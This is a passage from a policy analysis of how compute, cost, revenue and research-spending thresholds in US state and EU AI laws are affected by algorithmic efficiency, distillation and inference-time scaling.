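Suppose that a capability first requires a training run of 10^26 operations, the American threshold. Any efficiency gain would then let a developer reach it with a run below that threshold, but the EU threshold of 10^25 would continue to cover it until the required compute had fallen tenfold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, this takes log 10 / log g years, which is about 2.1 years at 3x a year, about 1.3 years at 6x, and about ten months at 16x.

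Falling chip prices also reduce the cost of matching a $100 million training run. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives a conventional rate, which Ho and colleagues used in 2024 as their yardstick for hardware. If the computation a dollar buys also doubles every two years, it rises by about 1.4x a year. With an efficiency gain of 3x a year as well, the cost of reaching the same capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

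| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 | Time for $100 million to fall to $10 million, if computation per dollar doubles every two years | Cost after one year of a capability that first took $100 million, if chip prices rise by 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | $42 million |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | $21 million |
| 16x | 0.8 years | 0.7 years | $8 million |
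| 60x | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | $2 million |

The final column allows for a chip shortage. Moore's law describes a long-run trend in chip design, so it doesn't show what a developer paid to rent chips in a particular year, such as 2026. When demand exceeds supply, data centre owners can charge more for the same chip. But even if prices rose 25 percent in a year, a $100 million threshold would not stay in line with a fixed capability, because better algorithms lower the cost of training by much more. Without better algorithms, cheaper chips would take more than six and a half years to reduce a $100 million training cost to $10 million.

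A weakness unique to cost tests is that a chip shortage could bring a model under the law without any change to the model. At the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a 43 percent rise in chip prices would raise the cost of the same training run to $100 million, and the law would then cover the model.

These times are as uncertain as the efficiency estimates behind them. The confidence intervals collected in Epoch AI's newsletter together span about 1.1x to 300x a year. A tenfold fall would take 24 years at the bottom of that range and five months at the top. It is also unsafe to extend the calculation very far. Extending the 2024 paper's trend back to 2014 implies that algorithmic progress by 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but the researchers observed no gain that large in their data. They also warned that they had no compelling evidence that extremely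 small models could match much larger ones. Developers have already achieved well over a tenfold fall, but a thousandfold fall might meet limits that the formula does not include.

### Larger training runs and the number of models above the line

Better algorithms let some capable models fall below a compute threshold, while growing budgets push others above it. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training compute had doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that no model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when the United States first used that figure in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. If the largest runs kept quadrupling each year from then, they would reach 10^27 by about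 October 2026, and a model trained with just over 10^26 would have a tenth of the compute of the largest.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. It projects that 10 notable models will exceed the higher threshold of 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 will by 2030, with the number roughly doubling each year. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 for 2027 and concludes that a threshold meant to cover a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred.

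The projection could prove too high, because it depends on continued growth in investment and on how developers divide compute among their models. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that the largest runs may not always grow fourfold. The projection could also prove too low, because it counts only notable models (those that are state of the art, highly cited or historically important), while a threshold applies to obscure models as well.

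Under the American laws, a laboratory that releases several models above the threshold is still one developer. If 20 developers had trained the 200 models, ten each, the regulator would supervise 20 firms, and those with small sales would have only the lighter duties. The growth in the number of models is a better measure of the burden under the EU law, which regulates each model separately.

Whether this growth counts as over-inclusion depends on what the law targets. A law aimed at the leading developers might do better to exempt a model trained with a tenth of the compute of the largest run, but a law aimed at a fixed level of danger should cover most of the new models. Better algorithms make a run of 10^26 operations in 2028 more productive than one of the same size in 2024, so a developer that crosses the threshold later will usually have a more capable model than the first to cross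 it.

The same distinction applies to models that fall below the line. A law aimed at the leaders does not need to cover a model that reproduces a two-year-old capability with 10^25 operations, because that model is no longer at the frontier. But leaving it out is a serious omission if the law is aimed at a fixed level of danger. Efficiency gains therefore weaken a compute threshold meant to catch dangerous capability mainly because it misses models it should cover. If the target is the leading group, the main problem is that growing budgets push models outside that group over the threshold.

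### The $100 million floors

Legislators have tried to limit how many developers a compute threshold covers by adding a cost test. California's vetoed SB 1047 began with only a compute threshold, 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues record that the version the legislature passed also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. Under that version, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

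New York's RAISE Act still had the same two tests when the governor signed it in December 2025. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, a bill proposed in Arizona, HB 4098, also used them.

Because a model had to meet both tests, the cost floor could only exempt models from the law, and it would have done so from the beginning. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have met the compute test but not the cost test. If the price halved every two years, $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations by 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 by 2028. The floor would have worked as a compute threshold that rose as chips became cheaper.

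A rising threshold helps prevent over-inclusion. A university or start-up that could afford 10^26 operations only because chips got cheaper would have remained exempt. But the cost floor would have made under-inclusion worse, since developers of dangerous models could also have used more compute before the law applied. It would not have corrected for better algorithms either. A developer who found a way to train a frontier model for $60 million would have been exempt whatever the model could do.

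New York removed the floor in March 2026, before the law had taken effect, to match California's definitions. Neither floor has therefore been in operation, and the removal in New York is weak evidence about how well such a test would work. The revenue test that replaced New York's floor spares small companies more directly, and it does not depend on chip prices or the cost of a particular model.

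### What the two trends do to a developer-level trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is $1 billion a year in research spending, regardless of how many operations a firm uses or what any single model costs. Better algorithms and cheaper chips can affect whether a firm meets it only by raising or lowering how much the firm spends on research.

A laboratory that can train last year's model for a third of the price may spend the same money, or more, on a better one, as the leading firms have done so far. As Pistillo and colleagues explain, the price of compute has fallen, but developers have increased the amount they use even faster, so training has become much more expensive. Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year. Its report *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will need a thousand times the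 compute of the largest at the time of writing and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. A firm on that path would still spend more than $1 billion if it cut its planned spending by nine-tenths.

Reinvestment would also keep the leading firms above a compute threshold. A laboratory that used efficiency gains to train stronger models, without shrinking its training runs, would still exceed 10^26 operations. The evidence that leading firms reinvest is therefore a reason to expect both triggers to keep covering them, and does not favour either one.

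When the price of computation halves, some developers with unchanged budgets will cross a threshold of 10^26 operations, but none will cross a spending threshold of $1 billion. Over several years, a spending threshold could therefore keep many universities and smaller companies outside the law. This advantage is limited because much of the growth in large training runs comes from larger budgets, which also raise research spending. If spending across the industry doubled every year, a firm that now spends $150 million would pass $1 billion in under three years, even though its share of industry spending had not changed.

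The trigger fails if a small budget becomes enough to build the models the law is meant to cover. How soon this might happen depends on which costs fall. A firm might spend $2 billion in a year, including $200 million on the final training run, in line with Appenzeller and Perault's estimate that most of the cost comes earlier. If algorithmic efficiency improves by 3x and computation per dollar by 1.4x over the next year, the same run would then cost about $47 million. If its other costs stayed the same, the firm would still need to spend about $1.85 billion and remain covered. If every cost fell in the same proportion, it would need only about $470 million and could fall below the law's spending threshold.

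For a firm trying to advance the frontier, the first outcome is more likely, because salaries do not fall when algorithms improve and new ideas still need large experiments. A follower, however, can avoid much of a leader's spending by copying methods that others paid to discover. The research budget of the first firm to reach a capability may therefore be a poor guide to what later firms will need.

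A follower of this kind might spend $400 million in a year, some of it on one training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The sample trigger would not cover it, but the state laws would treat it as a frontier developer and require it to report serious incidents. After another threefold improvement in efficiency, it could train an equally capable model with about 7 × 10^25 operations, and neither kind of trigger would cover it.

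## Distillation and the reuse of existing models

A developer behind the frontier can save more than better algorithms alone allow by starting from an existing model. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. The compute and money spent on the teacher help make the student capable, but a count of the student's own training run does not include them.

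### How distillation works

A developer that distils a language model typically takes these steps:

1. It collects questions and tasks covering what the student should learn.
2. It gives them to the teacher and records the answers, often with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers itself.

A developer with its own copy of the teacher can also record the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next word, which gives the student more information than the chosen word alone. A customer who uses the teacher through a paid online service usually sees only the text.

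Generating the teacher's answers takes far less compute than training the teacher did. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters writes a million answers of 2,000 tokens each. At about two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10^21 operations, or 1/50,000 of the American threshold of 10^26. Counting the compute used to generate training data, a legal rule discussed in a later section, would therefore add very little to the student's total.

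Developers can also reuse a model by changing it directly, as in fine-tuning. They can prune it, removing the parameters that matter least, or quantize it, storing each parameter less precisely, to make it cheaper to run. Maldonado lists pruning and quantization alongside distillation as ways to get a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. In model expansion, developers add untrained parameters to a trained model and then train the enlarged version, which learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch.

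In each case, a developer that reports only the operations it performed itself leaves out the original training run. For a pruned model, that run can account for nearly all the compute used to make it.

### How much compute reuse saves

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) collected measurements of these savings in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They also cover two related techniques for training AI agents by reward. In kickstarting, an experienced agent demonstrates a task to a new one, which may later surpass it. In reincarnation, developers use earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one.

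| Technique | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Distillation | Up to about 10x less compute, as a general estimate |
| Kickstarting | About 10x fewer training steps to match an agent trained from scratch |
| Reincarnation | 10x to 15x less compute to match the earlier agent, 2x to 5x less to surpass it |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 percent less compute |

The estimate for distillation is the least certain. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute to match models trained without a teacher. A team of six trained Orca on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, using about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA took a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a version of Llama 2.

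The figures for Orca and MiniMA compare the resources used to produce a student and its teacher, so they do not show that the student was equally good. Pistillo and Villalobos also rely on the finding that students can be up to ten times smaller than their teachers, and infer that a developer could match a teacher's capabilities with a tenth of the compute. But a student could be that much smaller because it has lost some of those capabilities. An explainer they quote from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes distillation as passing on "a subset" of the larger model's knowledge and capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments they draw on were not designed to measure compute savings.

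DeepSeek-V3 is a more recent case of a developer leaving out the cost of training a teacher model. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, that figure excluded the cost of training R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model, even though distillation from R1 contributed heavily to V3's capabilities. DeepSeek had not published R1's training cost, so the size of the omission could not be determined.

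### The loopholes and proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos examined how developers could use these techniques to stay below the thresholds in the EU law and the 2023 US executive order. A developer could distil an existing model that was below the threshold and obtain capabilities that would otherwise require a training run above it. It could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student model that fell below. This second method would work only if regulators did not check for unreleased models.

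They propose two ways for a law to cover models made by distillation, kickstarting or reincarnation. The first would cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. The second would apply a threshold about ten times lower to models that reuse existing ones, which would mean 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Regulators could apply the lower threshold without knowing the teacher's compute, but it relies on an uncertain estimate that reuse cuts compute tenfold. If the true saving were 2.5x, the matching American threshold would be 4 × 10^25, and a threshold of 10^25 would catch many weaker models. If the saving were 50x, a threshold of 10^25 would miss capable models.

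For model expansion, they would also lower the American threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 if regulators wanted to account for the largest measured savings.

Their fix for fine-tuning is more exact. They wanted to exempt routine adjustments, which typically use less than 1 percent of the original compute, while covering developers who were in effect continuing the main training run. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that would detectably improve a model. In data from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, a model's loss varied by about 1 percent by chance, so they required loss to fall by 2 percent. Under the Chinchilla relationship between compute and loss, this takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 percent. They rounded this up to 15 percent and would count only fine-tuning that used more than that.

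Under this rule, a developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 would have to count both, and the model would exceed the American threshold. If the developer used only 1.2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, that compute would not count, and the model would stay below the threshold despite a total of 1.02 × 10^26. The current state laws are stricter because they count all fine-tuning a developer applies to its own earlier model.

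The rules are less strict when another firm trained the original model. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up that downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and added 10^24 of its own would apparently not qualify. The wording leaves some doubt, and the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law applies to them (*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

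The EU sets a higher bar for modifications than the 15 percent rule. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, that is about 6.7 × 10^24 operations. A firm that cannot find or estimate the original figure can use a third of the legal threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

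### New York's clause on distilled models

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered some distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classed a distilled model as a frontier model if the model it was distilled from met the Act's compute and cost tests and the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. This floor exempted cheaper models, such as a small one that a university distilled for a single experiment.

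The definition of distillation covered only supervised learning (training on examples of correct answers) in which a larger model, the teacher, helps to train a smaller one, the student, "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded students as large as their teachers and students that learned from rewards, with the teacher grading their attempts. The teacher also had to meet the compute and cost tests itself, so a model distilled from another distilled model could fall outside the law.

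The clause would also have had little effect on small firms, because the Act's duties applied only to large developers, those with over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models. A firm that spent $6 million on one student model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. It would have needed 17 such models to pass $100 million. The clause would mainly have affected companies that were already large developers, which would have owed the same duties for the distilled versions of their models as for the originals.

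The amendments that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause. In her memorandum on the original bill, she had complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). California's definitions, which replaced New York's own, do not mention distillation. Like the cost floor, the clause never took effect, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

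### Whether the teacher's compute should count

The case for counting the teacher's compute is that equally capable models should have the same legal status, however their developers made them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends that developers count a teacher's training as part of the student's development, because otherwise they could move most of a project's cost into legally exempt activities.

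The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will apply the AI Act. Technology's Legal Edge interprets them to mean that developers who distil or quantize a model must count the original model's compute as well as their own.

Counting the teacher's compute is simple when one company makes both models. A company that distils a rival's closed model usually does not know how much compute the rival used and would have to estimate it. The result also depends on the counting method. If a teacher took 8 × 10^25 operations and its student 4 × 10^25, adding them puts the student over the American threshold of 10^26, but a rule that covers students only when the teacher alone exceeded 10^26 would not cover this one. If the student is then used as a teacher, the added total keeps growing with each generation,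 even if the models are getting weaker.

A more serious problem is that the rule would cover too many models. A small model that a phone company distils to answer questions about bills would be assigned the full compute of its frontier teacher, even though it might have almost no ability in biology or hacking. Legislators could add a cost floor, like New York's $5 million, or require a test of what the student can do. Testing would fit the law's purpose more closely, but the trigger would then depend partly on capability, which is harder to measure in advance than compute.

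*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would leave the compute behind an openly released model out of a developer's total when the developer gets the model free from someone else, because reliable records of that compute are often unavailable and anyone can already get the capability easily by downloading the model. The paper suggests an exception if the same developer released the model recently, for example within six months. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model, restart its compute count from zero and continue training.

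The second reason is sound for a model that someone merely copies. It is weaker for a student model that combines the strengths of several open models, or for an open model that a new developer improves, because the result may be more dangerous than any model already available.

### A firm of thirty people

Suppose a firm with thirty employees distils a leading model and releases a student that is nearly as capable. The leading model took 3 × 10^26 operations and several hundred million dollars to train. The student took 8 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $5.6 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price per operation. The firm has $3 million in yearly revenue and spends $40 million a year on research.

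| Rule | Result for the firm |
|---|---|
| State compute threshold, 10^26 | Misses it |
| EU compute threshold, 10^25, counting only the student's run | Misses it |
| Training-cost threshold, $100 million | Misses it |
| Revenue threshold, $500 million | Misses it |
| Research-spending threshold, $1 billion a year | Misses it |
| First RAISE Act | The student could be a frontier model, but the firm has no duties |
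| Threshold ten times lower for reused models | Misses it at the American figure of 10^25, covers it at the EU figure of 10^24 |
| Any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold | Covers it |

The measured cases do not show that a student this cheap could come this close to a frontier teacher in every respect. But it would be enough for the student to acquire the one capability the law is meant to address. If the student stayed within a year of the best models, it would still count as frontier AI under the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so even a law meant only for the leading developers would have missed one of them.

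The European Commission could still designate the student model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. A regulator has no such option under a revenue or spending test, and lowering either threshold enough to cover this firm would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies.

### Acting through the teacher's developer

A developer-level trigger would still cover the company that made the teacher, but so would a compute threshold, because the teacher exceeded 10^26 operations. Under either trigger, a law could require that company to limit how many answers a customer can buy, look for groups of accounts sending unusual numbers of similar questions, or withhold the teacher's reasoning.

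A developer-level trigger can work better than a compute threshold when a large company distils its own model. New York's amended law requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model. A student model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25 operations does not appear to be a frontier model, even if its teacher is. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would require the company to report dangerous capabilities in any of its systems, including the student. But legislators could attach the same duty to a compute threshold.

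Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider a similar choice for firms that modify other companies' models. They expect regulators will need to make the original developers reduce the risks from modification, partly because modifiers are too numerous and varied for one set of rules. But they warn that original developers cannot foresee every change and may respond to such a duty by restricting harmless uses. If the original developer's precautions fail, a regulator with no power over the modifier may be unable to intervene. Williams and colleagues would therefore leave room for narrow duties on modifiers that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

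In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed bills that directly target distillers. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records that a House committee voted on 22 April to advance a bill against foreign adversaries that extract "key technical features" from closed American models. In August, Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) described the BLADE Act, which would require the executive branch to publish a list of foreign entities that illegally distil American models. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Hagerty, said it would punish "hostile distillation campaigns" against American companies.

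Both bills select their targets by conduct, so a foreign firm of thirty people could not escape them by being small or using little compute. Neither bill would reach an American firm that did the same thing, and the House bill's stated purpose covers only closed models. If the thirty-person firm had instead downloaded an openly released teacher model, that model's developer would have had no account to close and no queries to monitor. The developer could have acted only before release, by withholding the model or removing dangerous capabilities from it.

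## Inference-time scaling and the changing meaning of training compute

Better algorithms and distillation both reduce the computation a developer needs to train a capable model. A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and let it use more computation each time it answers. Running a trained model is called inference, so this method is called inference-time scaling. No compute threshold now in force counts the operations a model uses to answer a customer, so a model can perform better without coming closer to the threshold.

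### How extra computation improves an answer

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token takes about two operations per parameter, whether the question is easy or hard. For a model with 500 billion parameters, that is about 10^12 operations per token. The model can therefore use more computation on a hard question only by generating more tokens.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential from parallel scaling. In sequential scaling, the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next, so it can build on a partial result or correct an earlier mistake. In parallel scaling, the model attempts the same question many times, and software picks the most common answer or the attempt that does best on some check.

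Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. A programmer can run code against tests, but there is no quick test for a good business plan. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects the largest gains on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions, such as some mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

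Earlier models produced too many weak attempts for inference-time scaling to be worth the cost. Reinforcement learning after pretraining helped change that. The developer gives a pretrained model problems with checkable answers, has it write many attempts at each, and adjusts its parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. This makes the model better at long reasoning and at judging its own intermediate steps.

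This extra training can take fairly little compute. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, published in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate that pretraining took about 80 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 and later training about 20 percent. They warn that one model may not be representative. At R1's ratio, a developer that used 4 × 10^25 operations for pretraining would need only another 10^25 to produce a reasoning model, and the total would be half the American threshold of 10^26.

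In 2024, OpenAI published two charts showing how o1, the model behind much of the early criticism of compute thresholds, scored on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Its scores rose as OpenAI spent more compute on reinforcement learning, and also as the model spent more compute on each question. A later model, o3, used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, without its performance levelling off. Such gains are usually logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points. By September 2026, inference sometimes took as much compute as a small training run, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

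### Ord's argument against training-compute thresholds

Ord cites research from 2021 and 2023 which suggests that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. He turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

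The rule gives a rough idea of how much extra inference a smaller model would need to match one trained with 10^26 operations. The last column uses 1 and 0.5, the ends of the range in the research, instead of 0.7.

| Compute used to train the model | Extra inference needed, at 0.7 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 2.7x | 2x to 4x |
| 10^25 | 27x | 10x to 100x |
| 10^24 | 720x | 100x to 10,000x |

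Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that performs like one trained with 10^27 when its users give it 10,000 times as much inference compute. He also suggests that OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, may have outperformed a model pretrained with 10^26 operations while staying technically below that threshold. A user with a few important problems could use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference compute on those and the normal amount on everything else.

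Ord conceded that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference does not help. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times its usual computation might waste most of it. Raising the plateau takes skilled researchers substantial time, although he thought the leading companies were making rapid progress. Plateaus therefore protect a threshold better against amateurs than against a small laboratory with good researchers. They also make the bottom row of the table much less certain than the top one, because the research behind the rule predates reasoning models and described trade-offs at the margin.

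Legislators could try to count inference compute toward the threshold. Ord objects that whether a model crosses it would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The same model could be exempt when it answers a travel question but covered when a customer has it work on a proof for a week, and its developer could not know in advance which would happen.

He suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. He admits that this is more complex and gives developers less certainty. The lower threshold might also cover far too many developers. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues name seven companies that had adopted reasoning models by 2025, including IBM and Microsoft as well as the best-known laboratories. If nearly every new language model gets this kind of training,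 the lower threshold will in practice replace the higher one. A training run of 10^24 operations, enough to reach the lower threshold, cost about $700,000 at the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler assumed.

### Whether gains from pretraining have ended

OpenAI's next generation of models showed that a company could improve its products without increasing training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI had focused on scaling up the later stages of training for a smaller model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the pattern.

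A threshold set between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have covered the older model and exempted the newer one. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold low enough to include GPT-5 would also include GPT-4.5, the larger model it replaced. But one reversal does not prove a lasting trend, and Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably take more training compute again.

Nicholas Caputo argued in early 2025 that such a change could undermine frontier AI law in general. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, he uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the most that developers can achieve by scaling up pretraining alone, given the available data, chips and energy. He cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text. Leading models used around 15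 trillion, yet their developers already seemed to be having difficulty. Ord suggests that good text is scarce, since a much larger quantity of poor text remains unused.

Results since then do not clearly support the idea that pretraining has hit a wall. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months to estimate how performance rises with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend predicted. On this account, developers chose smaller models because they had found cheaper ways to improve performance in other stages of training.

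Training compute becomes a worse guide to capability if developers can get the same improvement more cheaply by other means, even if larger pretraining runs still work. Caputo's argument is conditional on the end of pretraining gains, but most of it also applies to this weaker case. He doubts that the AI Act's phrase about the cumulative computation used for training can cover reasoning models unless regulators stretch it quite far. He also thinks regulators have relied on knowing which few companies to watch. That becomes harder if there are several routes to the frontier and more companies can take them, which is a problem for developer-level triggers too.

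### Training compute as a ranking

Arnold and Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI reply that more training compute still helps when models use the same amount of inference. They give no data, but the claim is plausible because the developer of a larger model can use the same reasoning techniques as everybody else. If so, training compute can still rank models of the same generation, although GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are an exception because the later stages of their training differed so much.

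Ranking models by compute is enough for a law aimed at the leading developers, and Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A law aimed at a fixed level of danger needs more than a ranking. By Ord's rule, a model trained with 10^25 operations needs 27 times its normal inference to do what a model trained with 10^26 does by default. The larger model's users can buy the same increase in inference, so it stays ahead, but the extra inference may already have taken the smaller model past the level of danger that the legislators had in mind. Arnold and Bernardo accept that a threshold based only on training compute could miss models that rely heavily on inference.

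Ansari reviewed the EU's AI Act, the revoked 2023 US executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. The review does not cover California's statute, but that statute's definition of a frontier model also leaves out inference.

Once a law covers a developer, though, the developer's duties can extend to what its models do with a lot of inference. California's large developers must assess the risks of using their own models internally, which may involve much longer reasoning than they sell to customers. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) expects providers to keep assessing risks throughout a model's lifecycle. The gap therefore concerns developers whose models never reach the threshold. Erben and colleagues would leave it open because, they argue, people apply inference techniques downstream,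 after the developer has finished. This argument is less convincing when the developer itself sells the long reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

### What counts as training

Both laws and both sets of proposals count at least some of the inference that a developer uses to train a model, which makes the definition of training compute much harder to apply. The table compares California's definition, which New York and Illinois also use, with the Commission's guidelines and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper and colleagues' 2025 proposal for counting rules.

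| Computation | California, text in AGORA | European Commission | *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, but not the training of separate reward models | Counts |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Not mentioned | Exempt if they contribute only lessons for researchers | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Counts, unless the developer got the data free from others |
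| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not mentioned | Exempt | Counts, unless the teacher is an open model from others |
| Updates after release | Count if they are material modifications by the developer | Count | Not specified |
| Separate models working together | Each counts alone | No rule for adding them, unless the developer merges their parameters | Not specified |

In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate attempts before the developer can adjust its parameters, and generating them is inference. For AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues report that searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took 10^11. A rule that counted only the adjustments would leave out more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because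 its results depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model. California's definition refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which probably includes the attempts, but the definition does not settle the question.

Unlike the Commission, they would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, partly because the compute behind each example depends on how many others the developer discarded. Under the Commission's rule, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

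Reasoning models make this disagreement more important. In the earlier calculation, generating a million answers of 2,000 tokens each with a 500-billion-parameter teacher took 2 × 10^21 operations. If each answer ran to 20,000 tokens and the developer kept one attempt in 100, producing a million usable answers would take 2 × 10^24 operations. That is a fifth of the EU threshold of 10^25, not counting the student's own training.

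Technology's Legal Edge says that developers who distil a model must count the original model's compute, but the European Commission's guidelines exempt the compute used to train a teacher model. The Commission requires developers to count the original's compute when they build on its parameters, which would include quantizing it. A developer that trains a new student model on a teacher's outputs must count the compute used to generate those outputs if the data is not public, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

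The exemption for experiments may leave out even more compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports, based on press accounts, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or training runs for its products. Under California's wording, a company that trained three versions of a model and released the best would apparently count only the run that produced it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would count all three and require an itemised report that outsiders could audit. This approach leaves open how to divide basic research among the models it contributes to.

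Learning after release raises the question of when to stop counting training compute. The preamble to the AI Act refers to activities that improve a model "prior to deployment", but under the guidelines, later development by the same provider is part of the same model, and the provider should keep tracking the total. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^24 more each month to update it. If each update counts as a material modification under California's statute, the total passes 10^26 in the eleventh month of updates, perhaps without any sudden change in what the model can do. If the model instead improves by keeping notes that it reads before each new task, its parameters do not change and there is probably no training to count.

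Many small models working together are the hardest case to fit into these definitions. A company could set one model to plan a project, several to write code and another to look for mistakes. If all of them are copies of one model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the developer trained it only once, and the extra ability comes from inference and the software that connects the copies. If they are five different models, each trained with that much compute, the developer used 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total, but California's definition applies to each model separately and none is a frontier model. If the law added up their compute, however, a company with 50 narrow models for translation and image editing could pass the threshold without having anything dangerous. Caputo criticises the AI Act for regulating "models" when systems and agents may become the more important source of risk. *Practical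 Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* suggests that legislators may want to regulate developers or families of models, although its reason is that many models are nearly identical.

For most developers, these disputes will not decide whether the law applies. Arnold and Bernardo point out that the amounts usually differ by factors of ten. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, so a provider that reported 9 × 10^24 operations might have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still have followed the guidelines. The definitions matter most to a developer that is close to the threshold and can choose where to use its computation.

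### What spending and revenue tests would count

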